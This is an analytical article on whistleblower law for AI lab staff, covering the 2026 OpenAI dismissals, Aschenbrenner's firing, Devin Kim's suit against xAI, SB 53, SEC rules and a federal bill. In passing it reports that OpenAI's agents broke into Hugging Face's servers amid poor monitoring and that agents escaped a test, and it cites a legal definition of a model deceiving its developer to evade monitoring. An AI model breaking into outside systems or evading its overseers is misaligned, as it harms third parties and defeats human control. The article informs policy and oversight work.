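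On this reading, it matters a great deal whom an employee tells. A researcher who believes their lab is breaking the law by hiding a security breach could report it to California's attorney general, who subpoenaed OpenAI the same week as the dismissals in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. But if the researcher gave METR the same information without permission, the lab could fire them, even if METR understood the problem better than the attorney general's staff did.

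Bullock was describing whistleblower law, and other statutes can protect some conversations with outsiders. Section 232.5 of the Labor Code, which covers working conditions, could protect an employee who complained to METR about overwork, but probably not one who described an unreleased model's design.

The law also protects some reports that staff make inside a company. If OpenAI fired any of the three for telling a manager about something they reasonably believed was illegal, that researcher might have a claim. OpenAI denies that raising concerns played any part in the dismissals, so a court would have to decide why it fired them. The researchers' public statements are mostly about trust, monitoring and outside contacts, and do not clearly accuse the company of breaking a particular law.

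Bullock thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to private groups, though the dismissals might still have been wrong. The quoted post does not give a reason, but there are good ones. A government agency has legal duties and answers to the public for how it uses information, but a private group may have neither constraint. The employee would also get to choose the group, which might have poor security, take money from a competitor, or agree with the employee about AI. If the law protected disclosures to any organisation that called itself a safety group, companies would struggle to keep any secret related to risk.

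The best reply builds on the Right to Warn letter's complaint that whistleblower law does not cover dangers that are still legal. A regulator may be unable to act on a report that a model has become harder to monitor, and may employ nobody who can assess it. The people who can assess it often work at organisations such as METR and Redwood. Bullock's rule protects researchers who report to officials but not those who take the same concern to these outside experts.

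A legislature could also limit wider protection to reports made to a few approved expert organisations of the kind the letter's signatories wanted. It could require these organisations to keep trade secrets confidential, and protect staff who reported a serious danger without disclosing more detail than necessary. British law already protects some disclosures to outsiders, including journalists, when the worker meets extra conditions.

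That is a strong argument for a narrow channel to approved experts, but a much weaker one for sending model designs to a friend at another organisation, however good the friend's judgement. An approved organisation with legal duties would also start to resemble the government bodies that Bullock's rule already covers, so the two positions may be closer than they appear.

A wider law might not have saved the three researchers' jobs, because they say they shared nothing confidential and stayed within their duties, not that they leaked secrets for a good reason. But it could have made OpenAI explain the dismissals. If the law had protected contact with METR, for instance, Korbak could have sued on the basis of what he says the head of safety told him, and OpenAI would have had to identify the misconduct.

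### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had previously fired a safety researcher over a document shared with outsiders. In April 2024, it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He gave his account on a podcast that June, and thezvi summarised it in detail in *OpenAI #8*.

Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to protect its models and research secrets from spies, especially from China. He shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI later went through his communications and questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. He had also declined to sign the letter in which most staff demanded that the board resign during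 its attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

By his account, OpenAI's main official reason for firing him was a leak. About six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. He said sharing such documents was normal at the company. When he asked what was confidential in the document, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He considered that timetable public because it matched the superalignment team's announced mission. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming, because he could not remember everyone he had sent the document to. It also objected to his discussing AI policy with outsiders.

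Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. If so, the leak was at most part of the reason.

OpenAI disputes this. It told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised did not lead to his departure. It also disagreed with many of his claims about its work, including his description of its security. It said it had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it before he joined. No court seems to have tested either account. thezvi found Aschenbrenner's version damning if true and complete, but warned that it came from only one side.

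Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed sensitive material before sharing documents with people outside the company. Employees who do this can still get into trouble, because the employer decides afterwards whether they removed enough. People can honestly disagree about this, since a date may look harmless to a researcher who has seen it in public, while a manager may worry that it confirms the company's plans. Written approval of the edited document would protect the employee much better than careful editing.

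The main difference is that Aschenbrenner named the line OpenAI objected to, so outsiders can judge how sensitive it was. If that line was the worst thing in the document, dismissal looks harsh. Nobody has published an equivalent line from the 2026 case, which may involve something far more valuable, such as a model's design.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner shortly before his first equity, worth close to $1 million, was due to vest. The company offered him the equity if he signed its exit documents, but he refused and lost it. Unlike Daniel Kokotajlo's equity, his had not yet vested, so OpenAI was offering something new in return for a signature and could have enforced the agreement more easily had he signed.

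### Why labs insist on confidentiality

AI companies have serious reasons not to let each researcher decide what to share. Criminals and foreign governments would like to steal their models, and a leaked design could save a competitor months of work. Aschenbrenner similarly argued in his memo that OpenAI should guard its research secrets more closely. The 2026 dismissals also followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal. There is no suggestion that the three researchers were involved, but the incident may help explain why the company was checking so carefully for leaks.

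A company that often makes informal exceptions to its confidentiality rules could also weaken its trade secret protection. A conversation with METR under a signed confidentiality agreement would do little harm, but an unrecorded chat with a friend at another organisation could do more.

Some of the information is also dangerous. A full account of how AI agents escaped from a test could help someone else's agents do the same. Even a researcher who trusts the recipient completely cannot control who else reads the recipient's messages or breaks into their computer.

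Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the spirit of the Right to Warn letter was sensible but objected to it on grounds of trust. In Achiam's view, the signatories were asking for "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgement. Achiam wrote that lab leaders had long tolerated and even supported public warnings from their staff about AI risk, and that in return staff were expected to follow one rule: not to share confidential information. Achiam thought a narrower request to discuss risk without confidential material would have been enough.

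This argument has some merit. If managers expect safety researchers to leak, they may keep them out of meetings or hire fewer of them, and then fewer people inside the company will notice problems. OpenAI made a similar point about the 2026 dismissals when it said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

But staff also have to trust the company, and thezvi doubted that sharing confidential information was the only thing that could get an OpenAI employee into trouble. The 2026 case adds to that doubt if Balesni's account is right, because "speaking too much" to safety organisations is not the same as revealing a secret to them. thezvi also thought that protection for staff who publish confidential information, which the letter requested, was a lot to ask and not obviously a good idea. In a real emergency, an employee might have to break the rules and accept the consequences.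 That leaves companies with a clear rule, but it relies on an employee being willing to lose their career over a danger they may have misjudged.

Strict confidentiality makes joint safety research harder. Evaluators learn a lot by talking to the people who built a model, including which tests it may have seen in training and which results surprised the team. Researchers at different labs may also be working on the same flaw without knowing it. A commitment like the one Balesni worked on requires people from several companies to discuss how their models reason, which is close to what those companies most want to hide.

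Confidentiality rules hinder safety work more when staff don't know where the limits are. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal before the dismissals. The researchers have an interest in saying so, and there is no independent measure of how OpenAI's staff reacted. But the effect is plausible, because an engineer who hears that OpenAI fired METR's contact, without hearing what he did wrong, has good reason to tell METR less than the rules allow.

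OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing secrets by saying which policies the researchers broke and what kind of information was involved, or by letting an outside lawyer review the evidence and publish a conclusion. Employers often avoid discussing the details of a dismissal, partly to protect the people they dismissed and partly because of possible lawsuits. These researchers had already discussed their dismissals in public, so their privacy was a weaker reason for saying nothing.

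### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

During this dispute, the labs were giving selected outsiders more access. Altman had said in September that "employee-like access" for independent evaluators was a great idea. On 29 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary White House accord under which AI companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch and his co-authors pointed out that news of the dismissals came two days later, and argued that under voluntary arrangements a company shares only what it wants to.

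According to Nolan, OpenAI's earlier arrangement with METR and Redwood lasted only six days. Critics said METR had too little time and access to investigate the Hugging Face incident properly, but METR published a detailed report in late August.

Anthropic went further in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October. It had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and it compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

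OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

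The three researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or sharply limiting outside auditors' access. METR's place on the list shows that OpenAI did not end the relationship. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether METR's access is wide enough, because that depends on the agreed scope and on how OpenAI uses its power to redact.

These programmes address some of the objections to informal sharing, because the company knows who is receiving its information, can check their security, and can make them sign a confidentiality agreement. The assessors can also publish criticism that an employee could lose their job for publishing. For a worried researcher, an assessor who already has access to the relevant systems may be more useful than a journalist or a regulator.

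But AI assessors are less independent than bank examiners. Examiners work for a regulator, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't send them away. AI assessors have access because the company agreed to it, so they may hesitate to publish something that could lead the company to refuse the next agreement. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports only partly reduces this pressure.

The agreements also give rights to the assessors, not to the lab's staff. An agreement between OpenAI and METR does not by itself change the confidentiality clause an OpenAI engineer has signed. The engineer can answer questions within the agreed scope, but may still breach the clause by sending METR an unrequested document about a different model, showing Apollo a file that OpenAI cleared only for METR, or discussing the same result with a university researcher who has no agreement with the company.

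Even within the scope, the engineer depends on the company's later judgment of what was appropriate. Korbak had an official role in dealing with an evaluator OpenAI had chosen, and he says the company fired him over how he did that job. An employee in the same position in 2027 would be safer with a written promise that they may tell the assessors anything relevant to safety and that the company will not punish good-faith disclosures. The assessors would then have to protect the information, and the employee would not have to guess how much to leave out.

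## California's whistleblower law and Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Charlie Bullock says California staff can safely report to officials and managers, but not to private safety groups. That largely describes section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Since January 2026, another state law, SB 53, has also protected some frontier lab staff who report catastrophic dangers, even if nobody has broken the law. xAI fired the engineer Devin Kim in September 2025, before SB 53's protections took effect, so he is suing under section 1102.5.

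### Reports of illegal conduct

Under section 1102.5, as printed in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. A reasonable mistake about the law does not remove the protection. The employee can give the information to:

- a government or law enforcement agency;
- a person with authority over the employee;
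- another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem;
- a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

An employer can't punish someone for such a report, or because it believes the person has made or may make one. It also can't punish an employee for refusing to take part in something illegal. A new employer can't retaliate over a report the employee made in an earlier job, which is useful for AI staff because they often move between labs.

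The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job. Without that rule, a lab could argue that a tester who reported a dangerous result was only doing what it paid them to do. The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that a report can be protected even if its recipient already knew about the violation.

Section 1102.5 also bars employers from making or enforcing any rule or policy that prevents these reports, so a lab can't forbid its staff to tell the attorney general about a suspected crime. But the section does not apply to rules that protect trade secrets, or to action against employees who reveal them. Suppose an engineer reports that a lab illegally hid a data breach, and attaches the source code of its newest model. The lab could say it fired the engineer over the code. The engineer would be safer describing the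 breach without including the code, although federal law separately protects some confidential disclosures of trade secrets to the government.

An employee who wins can recover lost pay, and the employer may have to reinstate them, according to Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice*. The court can also order the employer to pay the employee's legal fees. The civil penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, a negligible amount for a frontier lab.

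### Who has to prove what

Under Section 1102.6, the employee first has to show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the firing. The report does not have to be the main reason.

The employer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This higher standard requires the claim to be highly probable. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that employees do not also have to prove that the employer's stated reason was false.

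For example, a lab might fire a tester for repeated lateness a week after the tester reported an illegal cover-up to a manager. If the manager had complained to a colleague about the report, the tester could probably complete the first step. The lab would then need convincing evidence that it would have fired the tester for lateness alone. Records of recent firings of other people who were equally late would help a great deal. If the lab had tolerated lateness from everyone else, it would probably lose, even if the tester was late.

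These rules favor employees more than most employment law does, but they apply only if the employee made a protected report. An employee fired for a blog post, or for telling a manager about a danger that broke no law, would fail at the first step under section 1102.5.

### What SB 53 added in 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, partly fills that gap. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a model theft that leads to someone's death, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

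A covered employee can report either of two things. One is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger, but does not have to identify a law that the lab has broken. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

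- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The employee can also report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. Frontier developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and they normally have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. If one of these larger developers skips tests it promised in its framework, a researcher who learns of it can report the violation. But each developer writes its own framework, so staff have fewer possible violations to report if the framework promises little.

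Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. If their jobs included managing such risks and they had specific grounds for concern, SB 53 probably protected their warning. Section 1102.5 would have protected it only if they reasonably believed the poor monitoring was illegal.

SB 53 is also stricter about agreements than section 1102.5, which mentions an employer's rules and policies. SB 53 expressly bars frontier developers from entering into or enforcing a contract that prevents a protected report, and it has no exception for trade secrets. A covered employee at xAI could therefore give the attorney general the results of a bioweapons test that a model failed, even though the company's confidentiality clause covers them. The report is exempt from California's public records law, and the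 attorney general must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before passing it to other agencies.

A protected report can go only to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. California's Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, although the same law requires it to accept incident reports from the public. A researcher who used the office's public form to report a danger that broke no law could therefore lose the protection.

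Labs with revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that their information shows a danger or violation. The lab must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. The Right to Warn letter had asked for a similar channel that also reached people outside the company.

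Retaliation claims under SB 53 follow the same order of proof as those under section 1102.6. The employee can recover legal fees and ask for a temporary injunction, for instance to get their job back during the case. The judge must consider whether the firing would frighten other covered employees, and the injunction stays in force during an appeal. SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million apply to violations of its transparency rules, not to retaliation.

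### People outside both laws

A freelance tester hired to attack a lab's models may learn as much about their dangers as anyone on the lab's staff. The legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections to address opposition to the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Section 1102.5 also covers only employees, though it can protect someone who works at the lab through a staffing agency, because its definition of an employer includes some companies that use agency workers. A genuine freelancer has to rely on their contract.

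An engineer who maintains a lab's billing system is probably not a covered employee, in which case SB 53 would not protect them for reporting that a model gives good instructions for making a virus. The engineer could still use section 1102.5 to report that the lab had lied about the danger or broken its published framework, because SB 53 made both illegal. A lab could also argue that a junior member of its safety team is not covered, because running tests is different from being "responsible" for assessing the risk. No court seems to have decided what "responsible" means here.

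Neither law protects an employee, even the head of a safety team, for disclosing a danger to a journalist or on social media, however serious the danger and however accurate the criticism. An employee fired for reporting a danger to the attorney general could have a strong claim, but if they later published the same facts, the lab could lawfully fire them for that. Jacob Coxon's warning about Anthropic and the rest of the industry would have been outside both laws because he made it publicly, and also because it was too general.

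The threshold of 50 people also leaves out some serious harms, because the harm must arise from a single incident. A chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to kill themselves could cause hundreds of deaths over a year without meeting it. The list of weapons does not include bombs made of ordinary explosives. SB 53 also excludes dangers from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, so a lab could dispute a report about a model's weapons advice by pointing to a textbook.

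One reason for these limits is that a company can't easily run a confidential investigation after an employee has published the evidence. Another is that restricting SB 53 to safety staff excludes colleagues who may misunderstand a test result. The second reason is less convincing, because the attorney general and the managers who receive reports can reject mistaken ones, and letting a billing engineer make one does little harm.

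### Kim's warnings about Grok

The law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) gives Kim's side of the dispute. Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and built the software it used to collect training data and evaluate its models. In December 2024 the company promoted him to lead its research tools and manage a team under Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. This probably made him a supervisor. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act does not protect supervisors, but California's section 1102.5 does not exclude them.

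According to the complaint, Kim began objecting that month to how little xAI spent on safety. In January 2025 he warned Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that Grok could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. He says he raised similar concerns with Ba. In July he proposed stronger tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions.

His other main concern was discrimination. From June 2025 he and Hendrycks studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently, and Kim told Ba that it was biased. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". In his complaint, Kim blames clumsy instructions that xAI had added to counter a perceived political bias, while xAI blamed bad code. Kim then moved to the safety team full-time. In August he sent a written report on discrimination to the legal department, and Ba received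 a copy.

Kim alleges that Ba was openly hostile to this work, telling him that "AI safety is useless" and, on another occasion, that AI "will kill us all anyway". The complaint says that Elon Musk wanted xAI to follow the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored his instructions to do so.

On Friday 12 September, Kim updated Musk on the safety project. By Kim's account, Musk said that Ba had been unable to name any rubric xAI used to evaluate its models. On Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, said the project was "not working out", and fired him. Kim had planned to demonstrate his findings to the company's leaders that week. During the meeting, Kim called Hendrycks, who objected that there was no basis for the dismissal.

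Kim sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026. SpaceX had bought xAI in February, after the firing, and according to the complaint SpaceX took on xAI's liabilities. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that the suit came three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing. That timing may have put more pressure on the company, but it gives little reason to believe or doubt the allegations.

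### Did Kim report something illegal?

The governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, 14 days after Ba fired Kim, and it took effect in January 2026. Kim's lawyers do not cite it. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) shows that the legislature last amended section 1102.5 in 2023, so that section already applied in its present form when he was fired. Kim therefore has to show that he reasonably believed he was reporting a violation of law, not just a dangerous model.

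SB 53 would have helped Kim only in part. Once he joined the safety team, he would probably have been a covered employee, and his warning that Grok could help someone make anthrax is close to what the law describes. But he gave his earlier warnings before that, while he was running research tools. His last reports before he was fired were mostly about racial bias in the chatbot, which is not a catastrophic risk under the law.

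For the weapons warnings, the complaint cites a federal law against distributing information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction. The provision applies when someone gives the information to a person "knowing" that the person intends to use it for a violent federal crime. Kim's lawyers use a looser standard, writing that xAI knew or "had reason to know" of such users. xAI can argue that a chatbot answering a stranger's question does not meet the law's knowledge requirement. Kim does not have to prove that xAI committed this crime, but he has to show that an engineer in his position could reasonably have believed it did.

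On discrimination, the complaint relies on a section of California's Government Code declaring that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems. The section is helpful as a statement of public policy, but it comes from a law about the state government's own use of AI and does not clearly impose a duty on companies. Kim may have a better argument under consumer law, which bars companies from claiming qualities their products lack. If xAI told customers that Grok was fair and accurate while its own tests showed racial bias, Kim could reasonably have believed this was illegal.

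Kim's warnings to his managers may also not count as protected reports. According to the complaint, he warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts, but the particular conversations it describes are mostly about danger and bias. xAI could say that he and Ba simply disagreed about how much testing Grok needed. In *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), a California appeals court accepted that a debatable difference of opinion over policy is not a protected report. Kim's written report to the legal department could be his best evidence, since people usually send a report there because they see a legal problem, but its text is not public.

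Kim must also have told someone the law covers. Ba and Musk had authority over him, and the head of legal could presumably investigate. Hendrycks was an adviser, so xAI might argue that he was not an employee with power to correct the problem. That argument matters less because Kim also told the other three.

### Why did xAI fire him?

If Kim made a protected report, he has a good chance of showing that it contributed to his dismissal. Ba knew about the bias findings, allegedly disliked safety work, and fired him one working day after he had spoken to Musk. The law also covers an employer that fires someone because it expects a report, so xAI could not defend itself by arguing that Kim had not yet given his presentation. The timing also helps Kim's second claim, under section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which presumes retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of protected activity, though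 the employer can rebut the presumption.

The reason Ba allegedly gave could hurt xAI at the next step. The company would have to prove a reason independent of Kim's reports, but "not working out" referred to the safety project that produced those reports. xAI might have evidence that the project was slow or badly run. It could also point out that Kim had complained since December 2024 without losing his job. A personal quarrel could also explain the firing, since Kim's work may have embarrassed Ba in front of Musk. But if the reports caused the embarrassment, they still contributed to the firing.

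Kim says Hendrycks told him that Ba repeatedly changed his explanation that night. Shifting explanations can be strong evidence that an employer is hiding its real reason, but Hendrycks would have to testify to them himself. He also co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that appointed Kim as its president the week before the lawsuit, and xAI's lawyers would certainly raise this connection. Kim also alleges that Ba made and withdrew a series of false accusations when he fired him, but the complaint does not specify them.

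The suit also accuses xAI of unfair competition, of wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, and of breaking its duty of good faith by firing Kim partly to stop his equity from vesting. He is asking for lost pay and benefits, damages for emotional distress, punitive damages and legal fees.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the suit in June, as Claims Journal reported. By early December there seemed to be no published ruling, settlement or detailed reply from either company, so all of these allegations remain untested. Kim asked for a jury trial. If he signed an arbitration agreement like OpenAI's, xAI could try to move the case to a private arbitrator.

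### Testimony in New York

Kim repeated his allegations when the New York City Council questioned him on 16 October. He testified that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. If that figure is right, an anonymous channel of the kind SB 53 requires would have done little to conceal his identity, because managers could easily have guessed which of the three had written a report about safety training.

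Kang (2026) reported in *xAI Safety* that Kim also claimed the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. This could matter because section 1102.5 protects employees who refuse to do something illegal. But the complaint does not describe such an incident, and Kang was summarising a local television report.

SpaceX sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager for government affairs, after the council issued a subpoena. She said under oath that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying. Menin offered no proof in the published reports, and it is surprising but possible that a lobbyist would not know about the lawsuit. The council did not learn from her answer why xAI fired Kim.

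A hearing like this may be the only place where a current employee can criticise a lab in public and keep some protection. Section 1102.5 covers testimony to a public body conducting a hearing, even when reporters are present. The employee would still have to describe something they reasonably believed was illegal and avoid revealing trade secrets. It is less clear whether a California court would apply the section to a hearing held by a city in another state.

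Menin has proposed a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines New York collects from AI companies that break the law. The reward could persuade someone to risk their equity, but only if the lab had broken a law.

### An unrelated reason for a dismissal at OpenAI

Kim's case is unusual because the reason he says xAI gave him was about his safety work. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January and had given a reason unrelated to safety. Her team wrote the rules for using OpenAI's products. She had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotic content for adults and had told colleagues she doubted the company could keep it away from teenagers.

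OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation completely false. The company said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

All of this is consistent with either retaliation or the ordinary dismissal of someone who happened to be a critic. Executives in charge of product rules regularly object to products, so almost any who are dismissed will have raised an objection beforehand. A discrimination complaint is also a legitimate reason to investigate someone, and the colleague could sue an employer that ignored it.

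SB 53 had just taken effect, but adult content reaching teenagers does not meet its definition of a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 would protect Beiermeister only if she had told someone with authority that the plan would break a law, such as one protecting children. The press reports describe a more general objection. If she could show that she had done so, and that this contributed to her firing, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her over the discrimination complaint alone.

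The most useful evidence would be what OpenAI's investigators found, who decided to fire her, and how the company had treated other executives who faced similar complaints. OpenAI holds nearly all of it and has good reasons not to release personnel files, including the colleague's privacy. Beiermeister could demand those records if she brought a claim, but she does not seem to have brought one, and the public might never see the records under OpenAI's standard arbitration terms.

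## Federal and European rules that override confidentiality clauses

Devin Kim's case depends on California law, which bars employers from punishing certain reports. Two federal rules limit confidentiality agreements more directly. The Defend Trade Secrets Act shields people who give trade secrets to officials or lawyers in confidence. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, bars agreements that stop people from reporting to the agency. Both rules concern violations of law, so neither helps an employee whose lab is doing something dangerous but legal. A bill in Congress would cover such dangers, and EU law has covered some of them since August 2026.

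### Trade secrets disclosed in confidence

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets in federal court, but it also gives whistleblowers immunity. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local government official, if the disclosure is "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers secrets included in court documents filed under seal, which the public can't read.

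An engineer who suspects a lab of lying to a regulator could therefore show that regulator unpublished test results, or first show them to a lawyer and ask whether the lab had broken the law.

A court first granted the immunity in 2018, according to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*. A fired manager had sued her former employer for discrimination, and the company countersued, alleging that she had kept trade secrets and passed some to her lawyer. The judge found that the immunity covered this disclosure, which she had made under a court order. In a 2016 case, an employee of the insurer Unum had given company documents to a lawyer. The judge let Unum's claim proceed because the employee had not yet shown what the documents contained or that he meant to use them to report a violation. An employee may therefore have to defend a lawsuit before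 a court applies the immunity.

The immunity protects against liability under trade secret law but does not expressly cover claims for breach of contract. A judge would probably be reluctant to let a lab use its confidentiality clause to punish a report that Congress chose to protect, but the employee might have to argue this in court. The immunity also does not excuse breaking into a colleague's account to get the evidence.

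Employers have to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, or in a policy that the agreements refer to. An employer that doesn't can still sue the employee under the Act, but can't recover extra damages or legal fees. Many AI staff have probably signed a contract without noticing that it describes the immunity.

### Agreements that impede reports to the SEC

Under SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact.

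The SEC can act under Rule 21F-17 before a company has silenced anyone, so the rule is useful against clauses that deter people even though no court would enforce them. The SEC does not have to prove that the company intended to impede reports, according to *What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC's Whistleblower Rule?* by the law firm Allen Matkins. In the first case under the rule, the engineering company KBR paid a $130,000 penalty, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the SEC brought a record number of cases in its 2024 fiscal year. Penalties have also grown, and one of the 2024 cases, against J.P. Morgan's securities business over agreements with its clients, ended in an $18 million penalty.

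Some lawyers think the SEC has exceeded its authority. Bishop's *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* raises the possibility that Congress never gave it this much power. Companies have tended to settle, so courts have had little chance to decide the question.

In June 2024, a month after Vox published OpenAI's exit documents, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. On 1 July their lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair, alleging that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to whistleblower compensation, as VCPost's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC to Investigate 'Restrictive' NDAs* (2024) reported. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in large cases, so giving up an award removes a strong reason to report. They also alleged that staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to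 federal authorities, and that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC.

Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports that the whistleblowers wanted the SEC to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements, review what the company was doing to fix them, and fine it for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The reply did not address the complaint about what earlier agreements had required.

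The leaked 2024 release gives the allegations some support because it required the chief operating officer's written consent for disclosures. OpenAI could point to the release's exception for rights that no contract can waive, but a departing engineer without a lawyer might not have realised that this covered talking to the SEC. The rule also applies to private companies such as OpenAI. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private company, over separation agreements that made staff give up whistleblower awards.

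According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, the whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had received a copy of the July letter, then wrote to Sam Altman that he was concerned the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures" (Grassley, 2024). There seems to be no public record of the SEC penalising or clearing OpenAI. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of a record is weak evidence either way.

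Even a large penalty would have given safety researchers only limited help, because the rule protects their access to the SEC only for reporting possible securities violations. A lab may have broken securities law if it tells investors that its model passed a test it failed, but it does not mislead them by describing a dangerous model honestly.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

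Sayidali and colleagues use the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to illustrate the gap. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the danger and warned the government, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but only by government employees. Federal protections for private-sector staff mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as shareholder fraud. Most state laws also require the report to concern a violation, although New York's does not. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies the same gap as the most important in California's main whistleblower statute, and SB 53 only partly fills it.

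Grassley and five other senators, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced a bill to fill it in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports about:

- a violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
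- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

The bill would protect an employee who was mistaken about any of these, as long as the belief was reasonable. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors at any company, a much wider group than SB 53 protects. It could have helped Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a memo to OpenAI's board about weak security.

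Under the bill, staff could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor or someone else at the company they reasonably believed could deal with the problem. The list does not include journalists, academics or private safety groups, so the bill would not settle the dispute over what OpenAI's researchers could tell METR.

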